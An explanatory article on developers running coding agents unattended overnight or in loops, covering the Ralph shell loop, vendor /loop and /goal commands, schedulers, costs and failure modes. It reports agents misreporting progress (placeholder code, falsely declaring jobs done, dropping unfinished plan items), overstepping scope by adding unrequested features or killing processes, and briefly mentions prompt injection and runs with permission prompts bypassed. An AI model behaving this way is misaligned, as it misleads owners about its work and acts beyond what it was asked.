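# Unattended overnight and looped runs of coding agents by individual developers

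## What an unattended run of a coding agent is

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands, repeating these steps until it judges a programming task done. In an unattended run, nobody is watching the agent or available to answer it. The run may last one night or recur on a schedule. Since mid-2025, individual developers have set up such runs on their own computers and accounts, first with scripts of a line or two and later with commands that the agents' makers supply. Descriptions of the practice mostly involve Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, made by OpenAI.

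A model by itself produces only text. A program called the harness gives it tools by carrying out its requests to open a file, run a command or search the web, and returning the results. Claude Code works in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands to a computer. According to Anthropic, the agent can do anything the user can do from that command line.

### One agent loop on a small bug fix

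Within a single session, the model repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides the next step. This cycle is called the agent loop. Anthropic's developer documentation describes one such loop, which starts with a short request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model first requests a run of the project's tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. The harness runs them and returns the output, which lists three failures. The model then requests and reads two files, the faulty code and its tests. In the third turn it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its fourth response reports the fix in one sentence. The loop ends there because the response contains no tool call.

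So the model decides when to stop. In this bug fix, the passing tests are some evidence that it stopped at the right point. A request such as "improve this codebase" has no natural end, and Anthropic warns that it can keep the loop going for a long time. Developers can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but a cap can end a run before the work is done. A limit of two turns would have stopped this bug fix before the edit.

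Everything in the example, from the request to the test output, takes up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. When the window is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the older part of the session with a summary, which may omit instructions from the beginning. This hardly matters for a four-turn fix, but it can matter a great deal five hours into a run.

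A permission prompt is an agent's request for a person's approval before it takes an action. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's Manual mode, these prompts appear before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The agent would therefore stop at least twice while fixing the bug, at the first test run and at the edit, unless the developer had approved those actions in advance. If the developer had gone to bed without doing so, the agent would wait at the first test run until morning.

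In headless mode, a script starts the agent, which has no screen for asking a person questions. According to Anthropic, when an action needs approval and nobody can give it, Claude Code denies the action and continues the run. The model receives the refusal in place of a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A headless run is less likely to hang on a question, but it may finish with an essential step undone.

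Finished work is often a pull request, a proposed change to a code repository that someone must merge before it takes effect. Continuous integration (CI) is a service that automatically builds and tests each proposed change, so a change made overnight can have test results before the owner wakes up.

### The outer loop

An agent loop may end after a few minutes, when the model reports that it has finished. To keep the agent working overnight, many developers add an outer loop, a script, schedule or command that restarts the agent after it stops. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan et al., 2026), an academic study of the practice, illustrates the difference with a failing build. Within one session an agent can run tests and revise its change, while an outer loop can start a new session whenever a build fails.

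In *The Coming Loop*, the open-source programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes the usual pattern. A machine takes work from a queue, attempts it and stops, and the harness then determines whether the work is finished. If not, the harness continues the same session, starts a fresh one with different context or sends the task to another machine. In Ronacher's view, this changes who decides that the work is finished. In an ordinary session, the model reports that it is done and he reviews the result, usually after steering the model along the way. In an outer loop, another machine judges the model's report. An outer loop's stop condition is the test that determines when it ends.

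### Long sessions, single nights and recurring jobs

A long run can still be attended. Ronacher notes that Claude Code now works on a problem for thirty minutes or more without interruption, but a developer may sit beside it the whole time. In an attended session, the developer types a request, reads the result and types the next one. They can stop the agent at once with the Escape key, or type a correction that it receives between steps. They may not be watching closely. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) describes having five to ten agents at work in parallel. He is happy to hand off documentation or a check of test coverage, but closely watches anything involving authentication, security or finance. These sessions are still attended, though loosely, as long as he is at hand to answer.

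A run left alone for a night has a planned end. The owner writes the task, starts the agent and goes away. *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026), a first-hand history from the developer-tools startup HumanLayer, describes a similar run from August 2025 that lasted six hours. Dex spent half an hour with Claude drafting coding standards for a messy web interface, and another half hour refining them with a more experienced engineer. Dex then told a looped agent to make the code match the standards. Six hours later, the agent had written its own refactoring plan, worked through it and reported that it was finished, and Dex stopped the loop by hand. Colleagues mostly liked the result, but it soon conflicted with other changes to the code and the team never merged it.

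Newer tools can end such a run without the developer's involvement. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide from the Claude Code team, describes a command that lets the developer set a finishing condition. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks whether the condition is met. If it isn't, the agent goes back to work, unless the run has reached a turn limit.

A recurring job continues until somebody turns it off, although each run ends when its own task is done. After the six-hour experiment, Dex's team scheduled loops of that type to run once a night, so that they had one small refactoring to merge each morning instead of fifty. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that checks a feedback channel every hour for bug reports, then investigates and answers them. The instruction stays the same while the inputs change, so the owner may have written it weeks before the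 agent reads the text it acts on. Each run may take only a few minutes, and the owner need not be present for any of them.

Without these distinctions, a reader told that an agent "worked for six hours" can't know whether its owner was steering it, asleep, or no longer thinking about a job set up the month before.

### From shell loops to a default setting

Developers were using agent loops before they began leaving them to run unattended. According to Lulla and colleagues, the AI researcher Andrew Ng reported in March 2024 that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, scored up to 95.1% on a set of short programming problems when it ran inside an agent loop, while the newer GPT-4 scored 67.0% without one.

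Repeated runs appeared in mid-2025. Dex recalls that at a meetup of about 15 people on 19 June, the programmer Geoffrey Huntley talked about livestreaming an agent that coded overnight while he slept in Australia. In July Huntley published the method as the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, a one-line shell loop that gives the agent the same prompt file each time it stops. In August Dex and a collaborator wrote up their own experiment, with a headline about a looped agent producing six repositories in one night.

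According to Dex, the technique went viral in the last weeks of 2025, and Anthropic released an official plugin for it in December. On 8 January 2026, *The Pulse #158*, an issue of a software industry newsletter by Gergely Orosz (2026), listed the "Ralph method" among new ways of coding that were gaining popularity. These are signs of attention, not measures of how many people used the technique. Osmani remembers the experiments of early 2026 as largely confined to personal projects, where getting stuck did little harm.

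The vendors then added their own commands in spring. In March Anthropic added /loop to Claude Code, which reruns a prompt at a set interval. On 30 April OpenAI added /goal to Codex, which keeps the agent working until it judges the goal complete or uses up its budget of tokens, the units of text in which providers measure use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*. Anthropic added a /goal command to Claude Code in May. The Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) reported that OpenAI took its /goal command out of the experimental stage on 21 May, promising that Codex would keep working towards a milestone "even across hours or days".

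The practice got its name in June 2026. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said in an interview published on 2 June that he no longer prompts Claude and that his job is to write loops. Software Mansion's *Designing Loops*, a guide to the practice, presents writing loops as a third stage, after writing code directly and steering several agent sessions by hand. On 7 June Peter Steinberger, the author of the open-source agent OpenClaw, told developers on X that they should be "designing loops that prompt your agents". He called the post a "monthly reminder", so he had evidently given the advice before. By mid-July the post had more than eight million views.

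*Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026), an essay published the same day as Steinberger's post, supplied the term and defined it as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent". Osmani also wrote that he was sceptical and that developers had to be careful about token costs. Others disputed that the idea was new. In their review, Lulla and colleagues quote the objection that a loop is "a renamed cron job", after the long-established Unix program that runs commands on a schedule, and report that some developers suspected the AI labs of promoting a habit that consumes many tokens. They also found that several later guides build on Osmani's essay or cite the same few posts, so the guides' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

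Loop engineering and unattended running overlap, but either can occur without the other. A developer can watch a loop as it runs, or leave a single long session with no outer loop running overnight.

Anthropic also changed Claude Code's default settings in August. It had introduced auto mode, in which a second model allows or blocks actions in place of the user, as a research preview on 24 March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 7 August it announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, and argued that this makes it more practical to leave a model running for hours (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic later extended the default to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Headless runs still start in Manual mode, so a developer who scripts an overnight run has to choose auto mode explicitly.

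### The parts of a run

An outer loop keeps the agent working until a stop condition is met. The loop may be a handwritten script, a scheduled job or a built-in command. The work can range from a single refactoring to a daily pass over incoming bug reports. The owner pays for the tokens the agent uses overnight.

The files, networks and accounts an agent can access determine what it can affect. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment, can limit this access. Access matters more when the agent reads material from strangers, because it may wrongly treat text in a file, web page or comment as instructions, a problem called prompt injection.

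A person or a program then has to approve the agent's actions, unless the owner chooses to go without approval. An allow rule is a stored setting that approves a class of commands in advance. Auto mode leaves the decision to a second model. Bypass mode turns off nearly all permission prompts, though in Claude Code a few actions still trigger one, and any rule the owner has set to forbid an action still blocks it. Checking the output is a separate job, which may fall to a verifier (a test suite or a second model that judges the work independently of the agent) and to whoever reads the pull request.

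Supervision is nominal when a person owns the run and could look at it or stop it, whether or not they do. The agent has effective autonomy when the actions it chooses take effect before any person has examined them. Both can be true at once, as when a developer sleeps in the next room while the agent changes files on the laptop.

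## How a shell loop keeps an agent working

The simplest outer loop is a single line that a developer types into the terminal. Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, the post that introduced the technique, gives it as follows:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The line is a command for Bash, a program that runs what a developer types in the terminal. The word `while` makes Bash repeat everything between `do` and `done` as long as a test succeeds. Here the test is a colon, a Bash command that does nothing and always succeeds, so the loop never ends. `cat PROMPT.md` prints a text file containing the developer's instructions, and the vertical bar passes that text to `claude-code`, Huntley's shorthand for starting Claude Code. When the agent exits, Bash repeats the loop and starts a new agent with the same file.

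Bash restarts the agent the same way whether it has fixed a bug, changed nothing or crashed, because the loop doesn't check the work. The loop also works with other agents. Dex records an early version that started Amp, Sourcegraph's agent, and Huntley says any tool will do if it doesn't cap tool calls and usage.

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a paper on loop engineering, describes a loop as a repeated prompt with scaffolding around it. Huntley's version has almost no scaffolding, so the developer controls the agent mostly through PROMPT.md. Bash rereads the file on every pass, so edits made while the loop runs take effect at the next restart. Huntley named the technique after a hapless boy in *The Simpsons* and calls it "deterministically bad in an undeterministic world". The agent makes recognisable kinds of mistakes repeatedly, and he adjusts the prompt in response to each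 one, which he compares to tuning a guitar.

### Two iterations

The loop needs some files before it can do anything useful. Huntley first discusses the requirements with the agent at length, then has it write specifications, one per file, into a folder called specs. Next he runs the loop with a planning prompt. The agent compares the existing code with the specifications and writes a prioritized list of what is missing to fix_plan.md. Another file, AGENT.md, holds notes on how to build and run the project. He then swaps the planning prompt for a building prompt and restarts the loop.

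In an imaginary project to build a small programming language, fix_plan.md begins with a missing function that splits text into words, followed by a bug in how the language handles comments. With a building prompt like Huntley's, the first iteration would begin with Bash passing PROMPT.md to a new agent, whose context window holds nothing from earlier sessions. The agent reads the specifications and the plan and picks the item it considers most important, the text-splitting function. It searches the code to check that the function doesn't already exist, writes it, and runs its tests. Once they pass, it removes the item from fix_plan.md and makes a commit, a saved snapshot of the project in the version-control system Git. It then pushes the commit to a remote repository, reports what it has done and exits.

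Bash now starts another agent with the same PROMPT.md. This agent has no record of the searches, failed attempts or reasoning behind the new function. It reads the same specifications, but the plan is one item shorter and the function is in the code. The comment bug is now at the top of the plan, so the agent fixes it, runs the tests, updates the plan, commits and exits. The two agents did different work from the same instructions because the files had changed.

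Whatever an agent learns but doesn't write down is lost when it exits, so the project's state has to be kept in files. Lulla and colleagues quote Osmani's short version of this principle: "the agent forgets, the repo doesn't". Huntley asks the agent to explain in each test's documentation why the test exists. If a later change makes that test fail, the agent running at that point can judge whether to repair the code or delete the test. An agent that had to try several commands before one worked should record the right one in AGENT.md.

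Huntley insists on one task per iteration but lets the agent choose it. He allows more as a project matures, and the building prompt at the end of his post asks for the ten most important items at once. If the work starts to go wrong, he goes back to one. Other developers have kept the loop and changed the files. Osmani's *Self-Improving Coding Agents* describes a variant, drawn from the developer Ryan Carson, in which a script works through a task list in JSON, a structured text format.

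### Why a restart can beat one long session

Huntley objects to telling one agent to keep going because results get worse as the context window fills. He counts on having about 170,000 tokens. With Claude 3.7, which had an advertised window of 200,000, he noticed output quality declining at around 150,000. Each restart returns the agent to the part of the window where it works best.

Every new agent has to read the specifications again, which Huntley concedes is wasteful. To save space, he has the main agent hand bulky work to subagents, separate sessions that can read many files and return a short answer. His prompt allows up to 500 subagents for most operations but only one for building and testing the program, because hundreds of simultaneous builds would interfere with each other.

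Anthropic found restarting useful, but less necessary with a newer model. Its March 2026 post on harness design distinguishes a context reset, which starts a fresh agent with a written handover, from compaction, which summarises the context so that one session can continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a behaviour the company calls "context anxiety". Compaction wasn't enough to prevent this, so the engineers relied on resets. With Opus 4.5 the behaviour largely disappeared, and they ran each build as one continuous session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets "had become dead weight".

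One reason for restarting has therefore weakened since Huntley wrote his post. But compaction can still discard text that a later step needs, as Anthropic acknowledges, whereas files and commits stay on disk. Large tasks also still outgrow a single session. *How to do AFK Coding* (AFK means "away from keyboard") reports that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 can finish a small ticket in one go, but on a larger one the context fills, the agent compacts it, and the refactoring that should follow never happens. Its solution is to cut the ticket into slices and run a separate Ralph loop on each.

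*LoopsBench* (2026) compared four ways of keeping an agent at work on long programming tasks, and Ralph did much worse than a newer kind of loop. Ralph resolved 7.84% of the tasks, against 24.11% for the best of the four. It also went through the fewest fresh contexts. If each restart or compaction counts as a new round, Ralph averaged 13.24 rounds per run, while the goal modes of Codex and Claude Code averaged 32.76 and 34.69. Ralph didn't break finished work unusually often, averaging 0.17 regressions per run, compared with 0.13 for Claude Code's goal mode and 0.34 for Codex's. The gap in results can't be attributed to restarting, because the four set-ups differ in more than how they renew context and don't all use the same agent. The results still suggest that restarting alone isn't enough for long tasks.

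### Anthropic's plugin keeps the session open

The plugin that Anthropic released in December 2025 bears Ralph's name but doesn't restart the agent. It prevents the session from ending. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, the plugin's official page, gives this command for starting it:

```
/ralph-loop "your prompt here" --max-iterations 10 --completion-promise "DONE"
```

When Claude tries to stop working on the task, Claude Code runs a script called a stop hook, which blocks the exit and feeds in the same prompt again. Open Skill Index's *ralph-wiggum*, a copy of the plugin's documentation, explains that the loop runs inside the current session and needs no external Bash loop. As in Huntley's version, the agent can see its earlier work in the files and the Git history, but it also keeps the earlier conversation, in full or as a summary, which Huntley's version does not.

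Unlike the one-line loop, the plugin can end by itself. It stops when Claude prints the phrase that the developer chose, here "DONE", or when it reaches the maximum number of iterations. Printing the phrase doesn't prove that the work is complete. A lesson on the training site Panaversity warns that the hook accepts only an exact match and that the developer can't change the phrase once the loop is running. It advises developers to rely on the iteration limit for safety, but that limit is off unless the developer sets it.

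Dex tried the plugin and was disappointed. It failed in cryptic ways unless bypass mode was on, possibly because it was designed for a developer who is present. According to a commit message mirrored on GitCode, Anthropic had removed a background mode and made the plugin interactive only. Dex also complained that it installed hooks in places that were hard to find, and that its stop hook affected every Claude session in the same folder until the user disabled it. The plugin tracked its state in a text file, and deleting that file to try to stop the loop would break Claude in that repository until the user disabled the whole plugin.

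An update could fix these faults, but Dex's larger objection is to holding the session open at all. In Dex's view, the point of Ralph was to "carve off small bits of work into independent context windows", not to run forever, and the plugin doesn't do this. Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.5 weakens the objection for newer models, at least on work that one session can handle.

Dex went back to a five-line Bash loop, but he tried the plugin again on 1 January 2026, when he and Huntley compared the two versions on a livestream while building a side project. Five days later, Dex still had not worked out which of the resulting repositories, if any, solved the original problem. Anthropic's page lists 196,527 installs of the plugin, though that figure doesn't measure how many people leave it running overnight.

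### Six repositories overnight

The best-known early run came out of a hackathon at Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups. Four developers, including Dex, left Claude Code agents looping overnight, mainly to port existing software to another programming language or framework. They published their report in August 2025. In *repomirror*, the code repository that grew out of the experiment, yonom, dexhorthy and colleagues credit Huntley's technique as their inspiration.

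Their command was nearly the same as his. *RepoMirror* (2026), a summary of the project, gives it as:

```
while :; do cat prompt.md | claude -p --dangerously-skip-permissions; done
```

The option `-p` selects headless mode, and the long option after it selects bypass mode.

The team's package page, *simonsays*, lists the projects. One loop ported browser-use, a Python library, to TypeScript. Another ported a toolkit from the web company Vercel from TypeScript to Python, and a third rewrote a chat interface for a different web framework. The team also had agents build versions of two products, Convex and Dedalus, from text files of documentation. ThakiCloud's *Revolutionary Experiment*, a secondhand account, describes the browser-use agent running on a rented cloud machine and producing an almost fully working port by morning.

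The prompts were short. A 103-word prompt did better than a 1,500-word one, which made the agent "slower and dumber". One of the builders later said they had wanted to see whether agents could do this kind of task without the plan file in Huntley's method. The agents kept notes anyway, in a folder called .agent that included a to-do list.

*We put a coding agent in a while loop* (2025), a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, quotes the report's figures. The team spent a little less than $800 on running the models, the agents made about 1,100 commits, and each agent cost about $10.50 an hour. From these numbers one can work out how much agent time the experiment used:

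- $800 ÷ $10.50 per agent-hour ≈ 76 agent-hours
- 76 agent-hours × 60 minutes ÷ 1,100 commits ≈ one commit every four minutes of agent time

Each commit therefore cost about 73 cents. The 76 agent-hours average nearly 13 hours for each of the six repositories, more than a single agent would run in an ordinary night. Either some repositories had several agents or the bill covered more than that night.

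A commit every four minutes is also less impressive than it sounds. The agents committed after each change to a file, so a single commit might contain very little. Some commits may have come after the useful work was done, when the agents kept revising their to-do lists.

The ports were about 90% complete, and people had to finish the rest. Some of the browser demos didn't fully work. On Hacker News, a programmer who had done similar ports with Claude Code, but without a loop, said those were 80 to 90% complete. That programmer had made the agent port the original project's tests first so it could check its work against them. Another commenter argued that if one run of an agent produces almost good code, a loop will produce a lot of code of the same quality.

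Porting is a favourable test of the method because the original program already defines what the new one should do, so nobody has to write that down from scratch. Ronacher is wary of loops for code he cares about, but he says porting is one of the jobs they do astonishingly well, and he has used one to port his template engine, MiniJinja, to Go.

### Cursed, a language built over three months

In *i ran Claude in a loop for three months*, Huntley describes using his own loop for a harder task. It produced a new programming language and its compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. He had never written a compiler before. His opening prompt asked for a language like Go with its keywords swapped for Gen Z slang, and he let Claude choose what else to add. In the resulting language, Cursed, `slay` introduces a function, `ready` means "if", and `based` and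 `cringe` mean true and false.

When Huntley launched the Cursed language in September 2025, it could produce working programs for Mac, Linux and Windows. It also came with half-finished extensions for three code editors and standard library packages that he called "really wild and incomplete". According to Dex, the loop had built the compiler three times, first in C, then in Rust and finally in Zig. Dex also says Cursed has a compiler written in Cursed, but Huntley's launch post lists that as work still to be done.

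Cursed is good evidence that months of looping can yield a working compiler, but weaker evidence about unattended runs. Although Huntley let the agent code through some nights while he slept, he also spent time watching its output live for bad habits to correct. He watched the to-do list "like a hawk", and several times threw it away and ran the planning prompt to generate a new one. He insists that none of this would have been possible without a senior engineer guiding the loop. He expects skilled operators, whom he contrasts with people who let Claude "just rip unattended", to fix the remaining problems by running more loops.

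### Where the loop breaks down

An error in the specifications affects every iteration, because every agent reads them. A month into Cursed, Huntley discovered that his specification for the lexer, the part of the compiler that splits source code into words and symbols, defined one keyword twice for two conflicting purposes. The agent had wasted a lot of time trying to follow it. In another case, Dex wrote half a page on what a personal productivity app should do, had one loop turn that into specifications and another build the app, and read neither the specifications nor the code. The app was poor, and the specifications were far from what Dex wanted. Dex advises developers not to use the technique while they are still exploring what to build.

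Agents also treat work as complete when it isn't. Huntley found that Claude tended to write placeholders (code that compiles but does little or nothing), which he blames on training that rewards code for compiling. An instruction in capital letters in his prompt forbids placeholders, but he admits that the agent sometimes ignores it. He then runs more loops to find the placeholders and add them to the to-do list. Sometimes the agent makes the opposite mistake. A text search misses an existing function, so the agent concludes that nobody has written it, and Huntley wakes up to two versions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes agents in longer projects seeing the progress made so far and declaring the whole job done.

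In a plain Ralph loop, a false claim that appears only in the agent's closing message does no harm, because Bash starts another agent regardless of the message. But if an agent removes an unfinished item from fix_plan.md, the next agent works from the shorter list and skips that item. Huntley allows for this in the planning prompt by warning the agent that the plan "may be incorrect" and asking it to compare the plan with the code again.

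Some mornings the code doesn't compile, and Huntley has to decide whether to discard the night's changes and restart the loop from an earlier commit, or write new prompts that might rescue the work. Early in the development of Cursed, the list of compilation errors was so long that it filled Claude's context window. He gave the list to Gemini, Google's model, and asked for a repair plan that the loop could follow.

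The one-line loop has no stop condition. Lulla and colleagues include a machine-checkable stop condition in their definition of loop engineering, so the original Ralph doesn't qualify. In the hackathon run, most of the agents that had finished their ports went on to write extra tests or update their to-do lists to clarify how "done" they were. One detected that it was in an endless loop and shut itself down with `pkill`, a command that ends running programs.

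*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much larger experiment by Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, that few individual developers could afford. He put 16 agents in Ralph-style loops, each in its own container (an isolated environment on the computer), and told them to keep going until their C compiler was perfect. Over two weeks they ran nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000 in total, or about $10 each. The loops had no built-in end, but one agent accidentally stopped its own by killing every running copy of Bash, including the one that would have restarted it.

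An agent left looping for too long also starts to add features nobody asked for. Huntley calls this "overbaking", though he finds some of the additions "quite nice". Dex's example of overbaking is support for post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. At the hackathon, the agent that ported Vercel's toolkit to Python then added support for Flask and FastAPI, two Python web frameworks, according to ThakiCloud. In the *RepoMirror* summary, however, the projects stayed within their scope.

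Smaller additions can do more harm because they are easier to miss. Ronacher observes that models tend to respond to a local failure by adding a local defence. When a loop repeats this many times, the program looks sturdier but becomes harder to understand. Carlini had a different problem near the end of his project, when new features frequently broke old ones. He had to add continuous integration with stricter rules to stop new commits from breaking working code.

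Huntley recommends Ralph only for new projects, and expects it to get them about 90% of the way. He says there is "no way in heck" he would use it on an existing codebase. Dex used it on one in the six-hour refactoring that the team never merged. He concluded that code now takes so little effort to produce that it can be discarded, since running the loop again on the latest version with the same prompt would be easier than reconciling the agent's changes with everyone else's.

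## Scheduled jobs, built-in loop commands and the cost of a night

Huntley's Bash loop restarts an agent whenever it exits, but a developer has to start the loop. A job that recurs every night needs another trigger, which can be a timer on the developer's machine, an event in a code repository (such as a new pull request), or a scheduler in a vendor's cloud. The choice determines whose computer has to stay on, and it affects how the run ends and who pays.

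### Timers on the developer's machine

The simplest timers are cron and its Mac counterpart, launchd. Either can run a script that starts Claude Code in headless mode at 2 a.m. each night, regardless of what happened the night before.

Claude Code's /loop command repeats a prompt on a timer within a session. For example, `/loop 5m check the deploy` repeats the prompt "check the deploy" every five minutes. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, a prompt that comes due while Claude is busy runs once Claude is free, and several missed intervals produce only one late run. If the developer leaves out the interval, Claude picks a delay of between one minute and one hour after each iteration, depending on what it has just found. If the developer also leaves out the prompt, Claude Code supplies its own, which has Claude finish any leftover work, look after the current pull request,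 and then search for bugs or simplify code, so the loop can continue making changes after the original task is done.

Anthropic delays the start of most recurring tasks by up to half the time between runs, to a maximum of 30 minutes, so that many sessions don't call its servers at the same moment. Closing the terminal ends a loop unless the developer has moved the session to the background. Every recurring task also expires after seven days, following one last run, which limits how long a forgotten loop can continue.

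Scheduled tasks in Claude's desktop app don't need an open session. The app checks its schedule every minute and starts a new session when a task is due, provided that the app is open and the computer is awake. Anthropic says that the app skips a run if the computer sleeps through the scheduled time. When the computer wakes, the app checks the past seven days and makes up only the most recent run it missed. A code review set for 9 a.m. may therefore start at 11 p.m., so Anthropic suggests allowing for this in the prompt, for example by telling Claude to skip the review after 5 p.m.

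The /goal command has no timer, and each turn starts as soon as the last one ends. A small, fast second model checks the developer's condition using only the conversation. If it finds that the condition has not been met, Claude uses its reason as guidance for the next turn. The loop also ends if the second model finds the condition impossible to meet, or if Claude replies several times in a row without using a tool. If a background command is still running, Claude Code postpones the verdict, and after 30 minutes it asks Claude to check whether the command is stuck. An idle session does this at most three times before waiting for a person, a limit that earlier versions did not have.

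Codex's own /goal command has no separate judge. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the text of the goal is both the starting prompt and the test of completion, and Codex decides whether it has passed. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI /goal* (2026), Codex adds instructions between turns for the model to split the goal into testable parts and check each one against files, command output or test results before marking the goal complete.

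### Repository events and vendors' clouds

An event can start an agent at any hour without a timer. GitHub Actions, the code-hosting site GitHub's CI service, can start one when somebody opens a pull request or a build fails. Lulla and colleagues confirmed automated agent loops in 217 open-source repositories. In 180 of them, events triggered most of the runs, which were mainly automatic reviews of pull requests. Another 21 relied on a schedule, and 15 relied on both events and a schedule. These figures don't measure how many developers start agents on their own machines at night, because a cron job on a laptop or a /loop session leaves no trace in a repository.

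A run can start without doing any work. In one project, Lulla and colleagues found 6,290 recorded runs of a workflow meant to sort incoming issues. In the version they examined, the workflow's search for issues returned nothing, and none of the runs they checked had reached the agent. An owner who only glances at the list of past runs in Anthropic's cloud service can also miss a failure, because the service marks a run "Succeeded" if the session ended without a reported failure, even if the agent couldn't do what the prompt asked.

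That service, which Anthropic used to call routines, is still a research preview. The developer saves a prompt with a list of repositories and connected services. At the scheduled time, Anthropic's servers copy the repositories and start a session, at most once an hour. A GitHub event or a request from another program can also start a session. Each event starts its own session, so two updates to the same pull request start two agents. Anthropic drops events above an hourly cap.

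Other vendors offer much the same triggers. Cursor's *Automations*, from the maker of an AI code editor, lists messages in the chat service Slack and finished CI checks among the events that can start a cloud agent. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes starting GitHub's agent on a timer or in response to issue and pull request events. Developers can manage both these cloud jobs and jobs that run on their own machines from Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, as its *Create and manage agent automations* describes. OpenAI has two schedulers. Its *Automations* describes the one in the Codex app, which works on projects stored on the developer's computer. Its *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* covers the other, whose tasks can respond to pull request activity on GitHub.

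In late 2026 the main options compared as follows. The details for Codex automations date from May.

| Tool | Where the job runs | Must the machine stay on? | After a restart | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code `/loop` | Developer's machine, in an open or background session | Yes | Resuming the session restores loops with a fixed interval, but not those where Claude chooses the delay | The developer or the seven-day expiry; Claude can also end a loop where it chooses the delay |
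| Claude Code `/goal` | Wherever the session runs, often the developer's machine | Yes, for a local session | Resuming the session restores the goal but resets its turn count and timer | A second model judges the condition met or impossible; an error only the developer can fix; the developer |
| Claude Code desktop tasks | Developer's machine | Yes, awake and with the app open | The task remains, and the app makes up one missed run | The developer pauses or deletes the task |
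| Claude Code cloud tasks (formerly routines) | Anthropic's servers by default | No | No effect | The developer pauses or deletes the task; 72 hours without a GitHub connection |
| Codex `/goal` | Developer's machine | Yes | Codex saves the goal, and the developer can resume it | Codex judges the goal complete; the token budget; the developer |
| Codex automations | Developer's machine | Yes, with the app open | No runs until the app is open again | The developer, or a stopping rule in the prompt |
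| Cursor Automations | Cursor's cloud, or a team's own machines | No, in Cursor's cloud | No effect in Cursor's cloud | The developer turns off or deletes the automation |
| VS Code local automations | Developer's machine | Yes, awake and with the agent available | VS Code may make up a missed run | An optional end date; the developer |
| VS Code cloud automations | GitHub's servers | No | No effect | The developer disables or deletes the automation |

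Moving a job to the cloud frees the laptop, but the agent then works from a fresh copy of the repository, without the developer's uncommitted changes or local tools.

Switching off a schedule may not stop an agent that is already running. When a VS Code automation is disabled or reaches its end date, no new runs start, but the current one continues. The owner has to stop that run separately, and stopping it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. According to VS Code, turning off the editor's automation settings only hides the controls for cloud jobs, which keep running on GitHub.

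### Keeping a laptop awake

A laptop that goes to sleep takes the agent with it. Galea (2026), in *How to Run Claude Code While You Sleep*, gives a simple remedy for the Mac. Before bed he types:

```
caffeinate -i bash ~/night-shift/night-shift.sh
```

The first word starts `caffeinate`, a macOS program that keeps an idle computer from sleeping while another command runs. The rest starts his script, which works through a list of jobs one at a time and logs each one's output. When the last job ends, `caffeinate` exits too, and the Mac can sleep again.

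Closing the lid puts a recent Mac to sleep even if `caffeinate` is running, so Galea leaves the laptop open and plugged in all night. Claude's desktop app has a "Keep computer awake" setting with the same limitation. Galea could schedule the script with launchd or cron, but he finds scheduled jobs on a Mac awkward because of login windows and wake timers, so he starts it by hand, which takes him five seconds.

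He runs the jobs in sequence because the logs are easier to follow and five heavy jobs at once might hit a rate limit. An agent that stops at its first question wastes the rest of the night, so in his template for longer jobs he tells it to use a stand-in or a documented assumption and continue with whatever doesn't need his decision. In the same template, he asks for a morning report that lists the riskiest assumptions first.

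### Five starts a day on a Mac mini

A small desktop computer dedicated to running agents avoids the problem of a laptop going to sleep when its lid is closed. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, a post from 1 December, the developer Dan Holloran (2026) describes a Mac mini that has run agents on eight of his repositories since the summer. They include his blog, several small sites, three larger web applications and a command-line tool. The machine is headless, meaning it has no screen attached.

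Each day, launchd runs a shell script at 01:05 and then every five hours until 21:05. The script loads the login credentials, checks how much of the usage allowance is left, and then starts `claude -p` with a long specification as its instructions. Claude Code's usage allowance also refills every five hours, although Holloran doesn't give that as the reason for the timetable.

The session that starts is the orchestrator, which hands out work but leaves the coding to other agents. It runs on Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable and expensive models, and builds a queue in a fixed order:

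1. repositories whose main branch is failing its tests
2. open pull requests that fail CI
3. pull requests on which Holloran has left feedback
4. open issues, starting with the highest priority
5. follow-up ideas from earlier pull requests, which become new issues

The fifth item means the queue can refill itself, but the order at least puts repairs and Holloran's own requests ahead of work the agents propose.

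For each task, the orchestrator starts a worker, which is a subagent on the cheaper Sonnet model with a short brief and a fresh copy of the repository in a temporary folder. The worker makes the change, runs the repository's checks, and sends the diff (the lines it added and removed) to a separate Opus process for review. It fixes whatever the reviewer finds and resubmits the diff until the reviewer replies "No issues found". The worker may open a pull request only after that reply.

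As in Anthropic's Ralph plugin, a fixed phrase ends the loop, but here the agent that did the work can't end the loop by producing that phrase. The reviewer sees the diff but not the worker's reasoning. Holloran considers this essential, because a model that reviews its own work in the same context mostly agrees with itself. He mentions no maximum number of rounds, so a prolonged disagreement between worker and reviewer could use a lot of tokens.

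Workers push their code from a separate GitHub account, `grimicorn-agent`, which can open pull requests but can't approve or merge them. This is the strongest safeguard in the system because the account's permissions enforce it. The review loop is part of the worker's instructions, so it depends on the worker following them.

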